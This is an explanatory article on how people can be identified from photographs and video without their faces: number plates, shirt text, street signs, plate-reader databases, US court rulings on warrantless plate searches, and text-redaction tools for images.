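# Identification from photographs and video without faces: licence plates, text, location and scene details

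## Identifying details in a picture other than the face

A photograph or video can identify a person even when their face is not visible. A number plate, a name on a shirt, a recognisable street or a dog on a lead may match a record elsewhere that gives the person's name. Newspapers, schools, parents and anyone else who releases pictures of other people usually start by blurring faces, which leaves these details visible.

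An identifying detail, or cue, is anything visible in a picture that helps to establish who someone is. A *biometric* detail is a measurement of the body used to recognise a person, such as a face, a fingerprint or a gait. Number plates, shirts and dogs are non-biometric. European law makes roughly the same distinction. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to risk, defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software as non-biometric if it searches footage for number plates, specific clothes or a background, or if it follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket.

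That boundary determines which rules a piece of software has to meet, but it is a poor guide to how exposed a person is. A number plate falls on the side that sounds harmless, yet it can lead directly to a household. A second distinction is more useful to anyone preparing a picture for release.

A *direct identifier* singles out one person or household when checked against the right register. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts a definition that requires the attribute to single someone out "within a specific operational context", which includes information held by the publisher or third parties and public information. A licence plate is therefore a direct identifier for an official with access to the vehicle register, but not for a passer-by. An *indirect identifier*, or quasi-identifier,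 is a detail that many people share, such as a school shirt or a street, and it identifies someone only in combination with other details.

*Linkage* means matching a detail in a picture to another picture or record about the same person. Garfinkel and colleagues illustrate it with medical data. If a list of test results omits names and patient numbers but keeps the room and time of each visit, anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can join the two and restore the names. Because no publisher can know whether such a second list exists, the researchers advise against the word "anonymisation". They prefer *de-identification*, which means removing or altering identifying details without guaranteeing that identification is impossible.

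*Re-identification* is the reverse, establishing who someone is from de-identified material. Computer vision researchers use the word more narrowly, for matching the same person across images, which does not require a name. Matching can also reveal who someone is, because once software or a neighbour has matched an unnamed child in one photograph to a named child in another, the unnamed child is identified too.

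### The football photograph

In a fictional example, a parent posts a photograph of a children's football match after covering every face. The picture still shows a parked car with a readable plate, the club's name on the shirts, a street sign beside a church tower, and one child with unusual red boots and a dog.

| Detail | Record it could match | Who holds the record | What a match gives |
|---|---|---|---|
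| Number plate | Vehicle register; sightings from licence plate readers (cameras that read plates and store them with place and time) | The licensing authority; police forces and private camera operators | The car's registered keeper, or places the car has been |
| Club name | Membership list, team sheets, fixture list | The club and its league | A group of children, perhaps a date and a pitch |
| Street sign and church tower | Maps and street-level photographs | Mapping companies, with much of it open to anyone | The place of the match |
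| Red boots and dog | Other photographs; people's memories | Family and friends on social media, the school, other parents | The same child again, possibly with a name |

Only the plate is a direct identifier, but the register gives the keeper of the car, who may be the child's grandmother or a stranger who happened to park by the pitch. No authority keeps a register of children's boots, so a check against official records would miss them, but a neighbour who has seen the boots and the dog together could still recognise the child.

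Developers disagree about whether signs belong on such a list. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that alters people and number plates in street scenes, then looks for less obvious identifiers with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. The system leaves traffic signs unedited because they contain public information. The paper also describes an earlier system, SVIA, which replaces traffic signs along with people, vehicles, roads and buildings. Leaving signs alone makes sense for a mapping dataset, where the location is no secret. If the parent extended the same rule to street names, the football photograph would keep the detail that identifies the town.

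### Metadata and visible content

Cameras and phones write *metadata* into image files, such as the time, the camera model and often the GPS position. The free program mat2 strips metadata from files, but its developers warn that no reliable method detects every possible piece of it in complex file formats. They advise users not to assume a file is clean because mat2 displays no metadata.

Deleting a picture's metadata removes the coordinates but leaves a street sign or church tower as legible as before. The documentation of Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system, includes a warning that the metadata remover mat2 "does not anonymise" the content of files. The developers of its predecessor, MAT, tell users in the Debian manual page to blame themselves if someone traces them through a file's contents. Software can now do some of that tracing. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) tested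 a commercial vision-language model on pictures without location data, and it placed 40.2 per cent of them within half a kilometre of the true spot.

A parent can just as easily make the opposite mistake, painting over the street sign but leaving the GPS coordinates in the file. Metadata can also identify a place when combined with other details. A time stamp of 10.40 on a Saturday, checked against the club's fixture list, may be enough to identify the pitch even with no sign or tower in view.

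### How shared details narrow to one child

Suppose the sign and the tower place the match in a town of 40,000 people and, for simplicity, that all the players live there. The shirts narrow the candidates to the club's 200 members, and the players' apparent age narrows them to one team of 14. Only one child in that team wears red boots. The group of people who still fit is called the *anonymity set*, and here it shrinks from 40,000 to one without using the licence plate.

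These steps can be compared by measuring, in bits, how much information each one gives, a method explained in a primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. If a fact is true of a random person with probability *p*, learning that it is true of someone gives −log₂ *p* bits of information about who they are. One bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 40,000 takes log₂ 40,000, or about 15.3 bits.

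| The viewer learns | Candidates left | Share of the previous group | Bits gained | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 40,000 | | | 15.29 |
| Club | 200 | 1 in 200 | 7.64 | 7.64 |
| Team | 14 | 14 in 200 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Red boots | 1 | 1 in 14 | 3.81 | 0 |

Identifying the town provides more information than everything below it in the table. Singling out one person among everyone alive takes just under 33 bits, and the sign and the tower alone provide more than 17 of them. If the licence plate belongs to the child's family, a household of four, it narrows the town's 40,000 people to four, which provides another 13.3 bits and leaves two bits to find.

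The table is correct because each share is taken from the people still left, first 14 of the 200 members and then one of the 14. Multiplying shares taken from the whole town is safe only if the details are *independent*, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the odds of the other. Say that one child in 50 across the town owns red boots. At that rate, a team of 14 would have about 0.3 such children on average, so the boots would seem almost certain to single out their wearer and to provide 5.6 bits of information. But if the club plays in red and its kit supplier sells matching boots, seven of the 14 may wear them, and the boots then provide one bit.

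EFF shows the same effect with birthdays and star signs. A star sign alone gives 3.58 bits of information. It adds nothing for someone who already knows the birthday, and for someone who knows only that the birthday is in December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits. The football photograph has a similar overlap if the club's name includes the town's name, because the shirt then repeats some of the information on the street sign.

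When two details are statistically dependent, the pair can also reveal more than their separate frequencies suggest. In *Toxic pairs, re-identification, and information theory*, Cook (2017) finds that nationality and religion are surprisingly informative together, though neither usually identifies anyone alone. A religion with a billion followers may have a few hundred in a particular country, far fewer than one would estimate by multiplying the two worldwide shares.

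In the best-known case, which involves census-style records rather than pictures, postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of people in the United States. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this figure. Hayes (2014, *American Scientist*) entered his own three details on a website and learned that they probably fitted no other man in his postal area.

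Details in a picture can single out one person without revealing their name. If only one child in a club wears red boots, a viewer still needs a record that links the boots to a name. The club's membership list won't mention the boots, but another parent's captioned team photograph may show them and name the child.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues have tried to turn this kind of narrowing into a score. They give the example of a hospital picture with a patient's wristband, a room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they can cut the anonymity set to a handful of people, and a schedule of appointments could do the rest. They sort details into four levels:

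- details that identify by themselves, such as a face or passport number;
- details that identify once someone links them to other data, such as a full name;
- details that identify in aggregate, such as age, occupation or location cues;
- mostly benign context, such as belongings and home interiors.

In their scoring rule, one detail from a higher level outweighs any number of details from lower levels, which seems hard to reconcile with the argument that combinations matter. With the plate covered, the football photograph seems to contain only third- and fourth-level details, so it must score below 0.514 on a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum for a picture containing one full name. Yet those details narrowed 40,000 people to one child. The levels reflect how much outside information an attacker would need. Belongings rank last because a stranger can do little with a pair of boots, but the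 child's neighbours might recognise them.

### Tattoos, body shape, gait and uniforms

Some details are neither clearly part of the body nor clearly something a person puts on it, and how the law treats them depends on what the software does.

People choose their tattoos, as they choose their clothes, but a tattoo is as lasting as a face. Recital 16 of the AI Act lists tattoos with hair and eye colour among the categories that software may assign to people from their biometric data. The European Commission's page of worked examples counts comparing abuse images with a database of suspects' faces and tattoos as remote biometric identification. Software that only groups footage from one crime scene by clothes, bags and tattoos, without matching anyone against an outside database, does not count. These distinctions do little to help the person in the picture, because anyone who has seen the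 tattoo before can identify them directly from it. If the tattoo spells out a name, it is also readable text.

Whether body shape counts as biometric data depends on how software uses it. In the Commission's examples, police software that follows a fleeing suspect by clothing colour and body outline, without extracting biometric features, does not use biometric data for tracking. Software that compares a combination of height, frame, hair colour and gait with stored templates of known people does use biometric data.

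Gait is biometric, but it is visible only in movement. A video of a children's match shows how each child runs, even if the faces are blurred, while a single photograph shows only a stance. Software is unlikely to identify a child this way because it also needs a stored gait profile of the same child, but a relative may recognise the run without one.

A uniform in a picture is an indirect identifier shared by everyone who wears it. If it has a squad number, the shirt and number together are a direct identifier within the club's own records. A uniform is not a physical feature of the wearer, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* places sorting people by clothing or accessories outside biometric categorisation.

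### The order of work

Before anyone edits a picture for release, the first step is to list its identifying details by kind, including those in the file's metadata. The second is to consider who could read them, because different people can recognise different details. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker with no special skill who has the picture, text-reading software, search engines, public maps and AI models. They exclude people with private knowledge of the victim and experts who investigate at length. That assumption is reasonable for a holiday snapshot, but for the football photograph it leaves out the person a family may have most reason to fear, such as a relative under a no-contact order who knows the dog.

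Next, someone has to find every occurrence of each detail, which for a video means checking every frame, and then remove it. They can redact the region (cover or blur it), inpaint it (fill it with newly generated content), crop it out, or leave out the whole picture.

The last step is to test the edited picture by trying to identify the people in it. Jin and colleagues build this test into the editing. After each round, a model examines the picture again and lists the details that still support an inference, and the system edits those too. Even so, the same commercial model could still place about one picture in seven within half a kilometre.

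Testing has to come before release because, as Garfinkel and colleagues warn, published data is difficult if not impossible to recall. It also has to cover pictures already published and those likely to follow. If a parent posts a photograph of next week's match showing the same red boots, with a first name in the caption, viewers can link that name to the child in this week's photograph.

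## Licence plates and other marks on vehicles

The parked car in the football photograph has a licence plate, which the law requires to be readable. The plate number can be matched to a registration record, which gives the keeper's name and address. The keeper is the person who registers the vehicle and is responsible for its tax and fines, but does not necessarily own or drive it. In 2026 a deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, followed a rental car because it had California plates, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026). A register check on a rental identifies the hire company, and only the company's records identify the driver. More often, the registration record leads to the driver or to someone who knows them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, in *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), thought it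 common sense that the driver will usually be the registered owner or the owner's friend or relative.

### Who may look up a plate

In the United States each state keeps its own register, and the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 limits what the states may release. Congress passed it after a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989. He had hired a private investigator, who got her home address from California's motor vehicle department. The Act bars departments from giving out names and addresses except for listed uses, and curiosity is not one of them. Police and other public bodies may have them for their work, insurers for claims and fraud investigations, towing firms to notify owners, and licensed private investigators for any purpose the Act already permits. Police can look up a plate easily, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Ellison*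 (2006) that an officer who types a plate number into a police database is not conducting a search in the constitutional sense.

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency keeps the United Kingdom's single vehicle register. It gives keepers' details to police and to local authorities investigating offences, and regulations of 2002 also allow it to release them to anyone who can show "reasonable cause". Private car park operators use this provision to pursue unpaid charges. Anyone can enter a plate in the agency's free online service to see the vehicle's make, colour and tax status, but not the keeper's name.

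The European Union has no common vehicle register. Under the Prüm rules on police cooperation, police in one member state can search the vehicle registers of the others, and a 2015 directive gives similar access for speeding and other traffic offences. National law determines what private individuals can find out. In Germany, someone with a legal claim arising from road traffic, such as a collision, can obtain the keeper's name and address, while in Sweden the owner's name is public. A publisher whose pictures cross borders can't rely on the strictest of these rules to keep owners' identities private.

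Unlike the registers, commercial databases record where a car has been. EFF's *Automated License Plate Readers* describes Digital Recognition Network, a subsidiary of Motorola Solutions that gathers plate scans from repossession companies and sells the data to police, insurers and private investigators. Some private companies may keep scans indefinitely. The 1994 Act restricts what motor vehicle departments release, so it does little to limit companies photographing plates in the street. Enough sightings can make the register unnecessary, since a car that appears on the same street every night probably belongs to someone who lives there.

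### How a plate reader works

Police forces and companies mount plate readers on poles, bridges, trailers and patrol cars. A reader works in five steps:

1. Software finds the region of each video frame that contains a plate.
2. It corrects tilt and perspective so that the characters stand upright in a row.
3. It reads the characters, usually with a confidence score for each. A passing car appears in several frames, so the software can compare readings and keep the most frequent.
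4. It compares the result with a *hotlist*, a list of plates that police are looking for, such as those of stolen cars, and alerts an officer to any match.
5. It stores the reading and the photograph with the place and time, whether or not the plate was on the list.

Most of the data stored in the fifth step concerns people nobody is looking for. In 2021 EFF examined data from 63 Californian agencies and found that 0.05 per cent of scans matched a hotlist at the time of the scan. Operators keep the rest for different lengths of time. In the Ohio case, the vendor Flock Safety deleted images after 30 days, while the rival ELSAG system kept them for a year. EFF reports that retention periods elsewhere range from three minutes to several years.

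Operators also pool their scans. In just over a year, San Jose's police searched their own database 261,711 times, and other Californian agencies searched it nearly four million times. Police do not own all the cameras. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, had 1,636 Flock cameras when the Ohio court ruled, and law enforcement agencies owned only 667 of them.

*Motorists sue Westchester County over 1.6 billion license plate scans* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Westchester County, in the suburbs north of New York City, runs nearly 600 plate readers, has amassed 1.6 billion scans and has shared them with more than 50 outside agencies. According to the motorists' complaint, the cameras captured one plaintiff's car more than 2,400 times.

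### How often readers get it wrong

The accuracy of plate-reading software depends heavily on filming conditions. *A Robust Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition Based on the YOLO Detector* (Laroca, Severo and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that read 93.5 per cent of Brazilian plates in an established set of traffic videos, but 78.3 per cent in a harder set in which the camera was moving as well as the cars. Trial versions of two commercial products scored below 70 per cent on the harder set. A plate counted as read only if all seven characters were right. Software that reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 93 per cent of the time.

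Small, distant plates are much harder to read. For *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) collected low-resolution images of plates on real roads, five for each vehicle. Text-reading software got 1.7 per cent of the plates right from the raw images, 31.1 per cent after a neural network had sharpened them, and 44.7 per cent when the sharpened versions of all five images were combined. A plate in a released video may therefore be readable from several frames together even if nobody can make it out in any single frame. Newer software probably does better.

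Fixed readers work under easier conditions because each camera is aimed and focused on one stretch of road. If they read 99 per cent of plates correctly, 16 million of Westchester's 1.6 billion scans would be wrong. The plaintiff with 2,400 captures would have about 24 wrong records, but the other 2,376 would still show her movements. Some of the wrong records would place another driver's plate number where she had been.

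A misread plate can also set off an alert. At EFF's rate of 0.05 per cent, a network that scans a million cars a day would find 500 that match a hotlist. With 99 per cent accuracy, it would misread 10,000 plates a day. If a misread number is as likely as any other to be on the list, five of those would produce an alert about the wrong car each day, or some 1,800 a year. That is about one alert in a hundred. The true figure could be lower, because many misreadings produce a number that no authority has issued, or higher if the software ignores which state issued the plate.

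One such error led to a stop in San Francisco in 2009. The reader on a patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of a city worker's burgundy Lexus, which produced a match with a hotlist entry for a grey GMC truck. No officer checked the plate by eye before the stop. Police held the woman at gunpoint, handcuffed her and searched her and the car. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the federal appeals court for the western states held that an unconfirmed alert does not on its own justify such a stop, but the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

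Police in Aurora, Colorado, later stopped a family with young children because their plate, though read correctly, had the same characters as that of a stolen motorcycle from a different state. The family settled for $1.9 million. Hotlists also cause errors in other ways, for instance when police or a rental firm leave a plate on the list after recovering the car. EFF cites a 2026 report that found inaccuracies in 71 per cent of Flock alerts in one Californian town. Misreading alone is unlikely to account for a figure that high, and a more accurate camera would not correct errors in the hotlist.

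### Searching without the plate

These systems can still find a car when its plate is covered. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 2024 company presentation on what Flock calls a "Vehicle Fingerprint", which lets officers search by decals, bumper stickers, roof racks and temporary tags. The Ohio court's list of searchable features adds colour, body type, make and model, damage and after-market wheels. Users of some databases can also search for the words on a sticker.

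The Ohio case shows that a description of a car can lead to a legible plate. After ten robberies around Cleveland in December 2021, police had surveillance footage of a black Chevrolet Camaro with a temporary plate in the rear window and a black-and-white sticker on the right of the bumper, but they could not read the plate. An analyst searched the Flock and ELSAG databases for cars of that description and found a photograph of a Camaro with the same sticker, taken about three hours after two of the robberies and fifteen minutes' drive away. The temporary plate was legible in that photograph.

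A police database then gave the registered owner's name. He was on parole, and his parole officer told police that he had recently bought a black Camaro and worked at Chipotle, the restaurant chain whose hat two witnesses had described. Like the red boots in the football photograph, the sticker linked one picture to another, and the second picture showed a licence plate number.

A description can also fit the wrong car. *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), by the US think tank R Street Institute, describes a crash in Florida in October 2025 in which a speeding Dodge Durango killed three people. Investigators searched Flock's camera network, which correctly identified a black Durango that had been nearby, and charged the 23-year-old woman it was registered to. She spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car was undamaged.

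### The dispute over warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. American courts disagree about whether looking up a car's past locations in a licence plate reader database counts as a search.

Courts have held that drivers cannot reasonably expect privacy in a number the law makes them display, and a plate reader photographs only what a passing officer could see. Precedent on tracking is more favourable to drivers. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five Supreme Court justices agreed that long-term GPS tracking of a car is a search, even on public roads. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the principle to a week of location records held by a phone company.

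The Supreme Court of the United States went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to obtain from Google the locations of every phone near the bank, and the Court held that obtaining such records is a search even if they cover only two hours. The government had argued that short periods should be exempt because they reveal little about a person. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a time limit offers little protection when officials can pick the hours they want from a database of everyone's movements, and that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds.

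Three months later Judge Sara Hill, a federal district judge in Oklahoma, applied that reasoning to plate readers. The deputy in Tulsa County had searched Flock's national database for the car with California plates, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes Hill's finding that he knew nothing about the car at the time except its California plate. The search returned about 50 sightings across several states over a month. The deputy stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine in the car.

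On 1 October 2026 Hill ruled that the database search was unconstitutional without a warrant and excluded the drugs as evidence. She cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and described such searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*). In her view, the constitutional problem arises when police can passively record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and search that record for any purpose. The ruling does not bind other courts.

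The next day a California state judge ruled the other way in *SIREN v. San Jose*. Two non-profit groups had argued that the city's warrantless searches of its reader database violate the state constitution. The judge dismissed the case, reasoning that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets, according to Salonga (2026), in *Judge Upholds Calif. City's Use of Police License Plate Reader Data*. Nishar and Crocker (2026), writing for EFF, which represents the plaintiffs, say in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that they will appeal and that the judge ignored what the Supreme Court has held about gathering location data over time. In September a federal judge in California had also ruled that searching Flock's database is not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (2026)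 describes the San Jose result as far more typical than Hill's.

Police and vendors rest their case mainly on how little a reader sees compared with a phone. The figures bear them out:

| Case | Source of the locations | Records per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company | About 101 | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's Location History | About 720 | Yes |
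| *Sturdivant* (2025) | Plate readers, 26 photographs in six weeks | About 0.6 | No (on appeal) |
| *Kyle* (2026) | Plate readers, 50 sightings in a month | About 1.7 | Yes |

The Ohio judge gave weight to this gap. None of the 26 photographs tied the Camaro to a home, and for long stretches nobody could have known where it was. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* adds that *Carpenter* expressly did not call conventional cameras into question. A Flock spokesperson told Smalley that the Oklahoma ruling "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority". Making the searches harder would also hinder some investigations. In Cleveland, a description of a car led to a suspect in ten armed robberies when the footage alone could not.

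Another of the vendor's arguments is weaker. In KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024), a Flock spokesperson says the cameras store plate data and no personal information about individuals, but in the Ohio case, one query to a police database linked the plate to a name.

Critics object to density as the test because the cameras record every driver without suspicion, and police can search the record later, which was never possible with a patrol car. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that a right to privacy inside a private place means little if the state can log everyone who enters or leaves it. EFF also describes misuse by police, including officers who typed "LOL" or "idk" as the reason for a search, dozens of officers disciplined or arrested on suspicion of using the system to stalk partners or rivals, and a police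 chief in Georgia who ran more than 600 searches on an ex-partner and her teenage child.

*Chatrie* does not settle the matter. The majority opinion never mentions plate readers, and part of its reasoning helps the police. The majority distinguished an older case about a radio beeper in a car, partly because that surveillance stayed on public roads, whereas a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Hill replied that phones also move in public places where people can see their owners. That is true, but it doesn't show that a roadside camera can reveal what a phone reveals indoors. *Jones* gives her firmer support because it concerned a car.

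Higher courts will have to decide whether ALPR searches require a warrant. *Sturdivant* is now before the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) announced a brief there from EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union on 9 November. The trial judge, who ruled a year before *Chatrie*, called the question close and thought a warrant would have been "prudent and the best practice" because the investigators had time to get one.

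A second appeal comes from Norfolk, Virginia. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found that fixed cameras do not capture all of a driver's movements, but agreed with other judges' warning that the legal outcome could change as cameras multiply. The appeal goes to the Fourth Circuit, which held in 2021 that Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme needed a warrant even though each person appeared as a single pixel.

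Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that an automated plate check interferes with a driver's rights even when it finds no match, so the state must justify every scan and not only the later search.

### A plate in a casual photograph

A fixed licence plate reader records every passing car with an exact place and time. Only customers can search the records, and many systems delete them after a month or a year. A parent's photograph posted online records one car once, but anyone who sees the post can copy it, and no retention rule applies.

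A roadside image from a plate reader seldom makes clear who is in the car, but a photograph taken in a car park or driveway may show a child climbing out of it. Once someone has connected the child to the plate, every other record of the plate may also concern the child. Anyone with access to a plate-reader database, such as a private investigator with a subscription or a police officer with a personal grudge, can then use that single sighting to look up the car's history. A rule requiring police to get a warrant would not restrain the investigator.

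Editing should therefore cover the plates of every vehicle, including strangers' cars, and both front and rear plates in a video. Solid covering is safer than a blur, because software can sometimes recover a blurred plate. Other marks should be considered separately. A silver hatchback with its plate covered looks like thousands of others, but with a dented door, a roof box and a school sticker in the rear window it may be the only such car in town, and the neighbours will know whose it is. In the football photograph the car adds nothing, so the parent can crop it out.

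## Names, signs and other written text

A licence plate identifies someone only through a register or a database of sightings, and access to both is limited. Most other writing in a photograph needs neither, because anyone can search for it online. A club's name, for example, is easier to use than a church tower, which a viewer can place only with local knowledge or good software. The club's website may list its ground and fixtures and show a captioned photograph of every team.

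| What the text gives away | Examples | What a viewer may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Name badge, parcel label, prescription, e-mail open on a screen | A full name, often with an address, employer or illness |
| A place | House number, street sign, shop front | A point on the map, sometimes a household |
| A membership or opinion | School shirt, bumper sticker, lawn sign | A group the person belongs to, or a belief they hold |

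Some text belongs in more than one row. A parcel label gives both a name and an address, and a lawn sign links an opinion to a house. A house number means little alone, but together with a street sign it points to one household. The street sign also helps show where the picture was taken.

A driver who puts an opinion on a car sticker chooses to show it to the traffic behind, but a published photograph shows it to many more people, often with a date and a place. People tend to worry least about this kind of text (the third row) because the driver displayed it openly. However, EU data protection law puts political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership in a special category, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions.

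In the football photograph, the club's name belongs in the third row because it narrows the search to 200 members without identifying any one of them. The shirt may also show a squad number and a sponsor's name. If the sponsor is a local garage, its name can reveal the town even when the club's name does not, so a parent who covers the crest on the front but leaves the garage's name visible on the back has hidden little.

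### How software reads text in a scene

Software that reads text, known as optical character recognition or OCR, began with scanned pages. A photograph is harder, because the writing can be curved, tilted, half hidden or in any typeface. The work takes four steps:

1. A detector finds the regions that contain text and draws an outline around each, usually a polygon because signs seldom face the camera squarely.
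2. The software rotates and flattens each region so that the letters stand in a row.
3. A neural network turns the row into characters. It also uses what it has learned about which letters tend to follow one another, which helps with a half-hidden "BAKERY" but can turn an unusual surname into a more common word.
4. A program or a person decides whether the resulting string is private.

Errors in early steps carry through to later ones, so if the detector misses a name, nothing later can flag it. Better models have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. *Masking Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a system for hiding patients' details in medical images, acknowledges that its search is still limited by what the OCR picks up.

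Judging whether a name in a photograph is sensitive is harder than reading it, because the answer depends on the surface the name is on, who else is in the picture and who will look at it. "Okafor" over a shop is a business name that the owner wants people to read. On a letterbox it tells a viewer who lives there, and on the back of a small football shirt it names a child. A program that sees only the letters cannot distinguish these cases. Even the shop sign is no longer harmless if the photograph shows the owner's daughter sitting on the step.

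Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* that a row of digits may be a confidential record number in a hospital and mean nothing elsewhere.

Text that looks harmless can also reveal private information. The 9 on a birthday cake would pass most filters, but combined with the photograph's date, it gives the child's date of birth, one of three details that together single out most people in the United States.

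One way to avoid the judgment is to remove all text. The tool in *De-identification of medical imaging data* does this, but it also removes writing that researchers need. The football photograph would lose almost nothing, but a newspaper that blanked every placard at a demonstration would hide what the protesters were saying.

Another way to find identifying text is to match it against a list. *Masking Is Not Enough* compares the text in each image with the identifiers on file for that patient, allowing for small reading errors. A school could check its pictures against the class register in the same way. This would catch its own pupils' names but not those of a visiting team.

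Reading the text also creates a new record of it. According to *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (2025), ordinary OCR systems extract all visible text and leave plain-text copies in memory and logs before any redaction tool runs. Someone who checks sensitive pictures with an online service may therefore leave it a searchable transcript of the names they meant to hide.

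### Searching a plate database for words

Commercial plate readers can store other text when their software doesn't properly filter what it keeps. In 2024 the American magazine WIRED investigated Digital Recognition Network (DRN), which gets its plate scans from repossession firms. According to Xataka On's summary of the findings, *License Plate Readers Are Reportedly Collecting Data*, DRN's searchable database held photographs of cars with political bumper stickers such as "Trump". Some pictures without a car or plate showed political signs outside private homes and people wearing T-shirts with writing on them. The detector probably mistook these for plates, since a lawn sign is also a flat rectangle with large letters.

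Julia Weist, a New York artist, obtained a private investigator's licence, which gave her access to a database that she told Document Journal (2024) held billions of images and was closed to anyone without the right qualifications. She searched it for words instead of plate numbers, and "honk" returned a collection of joke stickers.

Other words returned less funny material. The titles of her prints, on Moskowitz Bayse's *Julia Weist* page, list the phrases she found. One print built around "proud" includes "Proud Veteran", "Proud Mom" and "Proud Ally", and another built around "believe" puts "We Believe Black Lives Matter" beside a line of scripture. A search for a single word can therefore find people by military service, politics or religion. Each result also has a location. What's on Los Angeles' *Julie Weist Private Eye* (2024), a review of her exhibition, describes prints that pair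 the sightings with satellite images of the neighbourhoods.

DRN's president, Jeremiah Wheeler, told WIRED that plate recognition helps find abducted children and stolen vehicles and limits insurance fraud. Those uses do not explain why a vehicle-tracking company needs a picture of a lawn sign with no vehicle in view.

Weist told Document Journal that she had followed every rule of her licence, but that serious problems remained. New York's Department of State later called her in to explain why an artist needed the licence, according to Autre's *Subversion Of Bureaucracy*.

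Search tools can now look for more than written text. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that Flock, DRN's competitor, was giving police a tool that finds images and records from a request in ordinary language. Flock Safety's page *Flock FreeForm* gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example, with results from video cameras as well as plate readers. The ACLU of Maine argues that people have to assume such searches could cover anything the cameras capture, including passengers and bystanders. It infers this from the product's design, not from a test, but the cowboy hat example supports it.

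Covering a licence plate gives little protection if a sticker beside it has unusual wording, because someone who subscribes to a plate database may be able to find the car by searching for those words.

### Text burned into medical images

Hospitals have dealt with identifying text in images for longer than most publishers. Some machines, especially ultrasound scanners, write the patient's name and date of birth into the image itself. Radiologists call this *burned-in* text, and deleting the file's metadata does not remove it. Researchers can add invented names to real scans and count how many a tool removes, so text removal is better measured in medical imaging than in street photography.

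Chen and colleagues built VisShield, a system that uses a vision-language model to find only the text the user has defined as private. To make its training dataset, OPTIC, they printed between four and ten invented details on each of 20,000 ordinary photographs and medical images. The details were of eight kinds, including names, addresses, phone numbers and diseases. Two commercial language models wrote 2,500 different instructions, each with its own definition of what counted as private. Pairing every instruction with every image gives 50 million examples, of which the researchers needed only 100,000 for training. The trained model returns a box around each private item, and the system paints over it.

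They scored the results with F1, a figure from 0 to 1 that combines *recall*, the share of the details really present that the model finds, with *precision*, the share of its finds that are correct:

| Method | Test images | F1 for names |
|---|---|---|
| VisShield | Images with invented details printed on them | 0.97 |
| VisShield | Real photographs labelled by people | 0.72 |
| Separate OCR program and language model | Images with invented details printed on them | 0.70 |

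The fall from 0.97 to 0.72 matters most for anyone handling ordinary pictures. Printed details lie flat on the image in one of six fonts, so the model hardly has to correct for distortion, while a name in a real photograph may be on a crumpled envelope. The third row is limited evidence because it pairs Tesseract, an old OCR program designed for documents, with a small language model from 2023. It cannot show whether Tesseract misread the text or the language model misjudged it. Newer models would probably narrow the gap.

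Asking the user for a definition solves part of the fourth step. A hospital can tell the model that its record numbers are private, and an example helps with unfamiliar formats. When the researchers tested passport numbers, which were not in the model's training data, its boxes fitted the text much more closely with an example than without one. But a definition such as "names are private" still covers the names on both the shop and the letterbox.

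A model with high recall can also leave private details in many images. VisShield's recall on the printed images averaged about 98 per cent. At that rate, if each image has seven private details and the misses are independent, about one image in eight keeps at least one.

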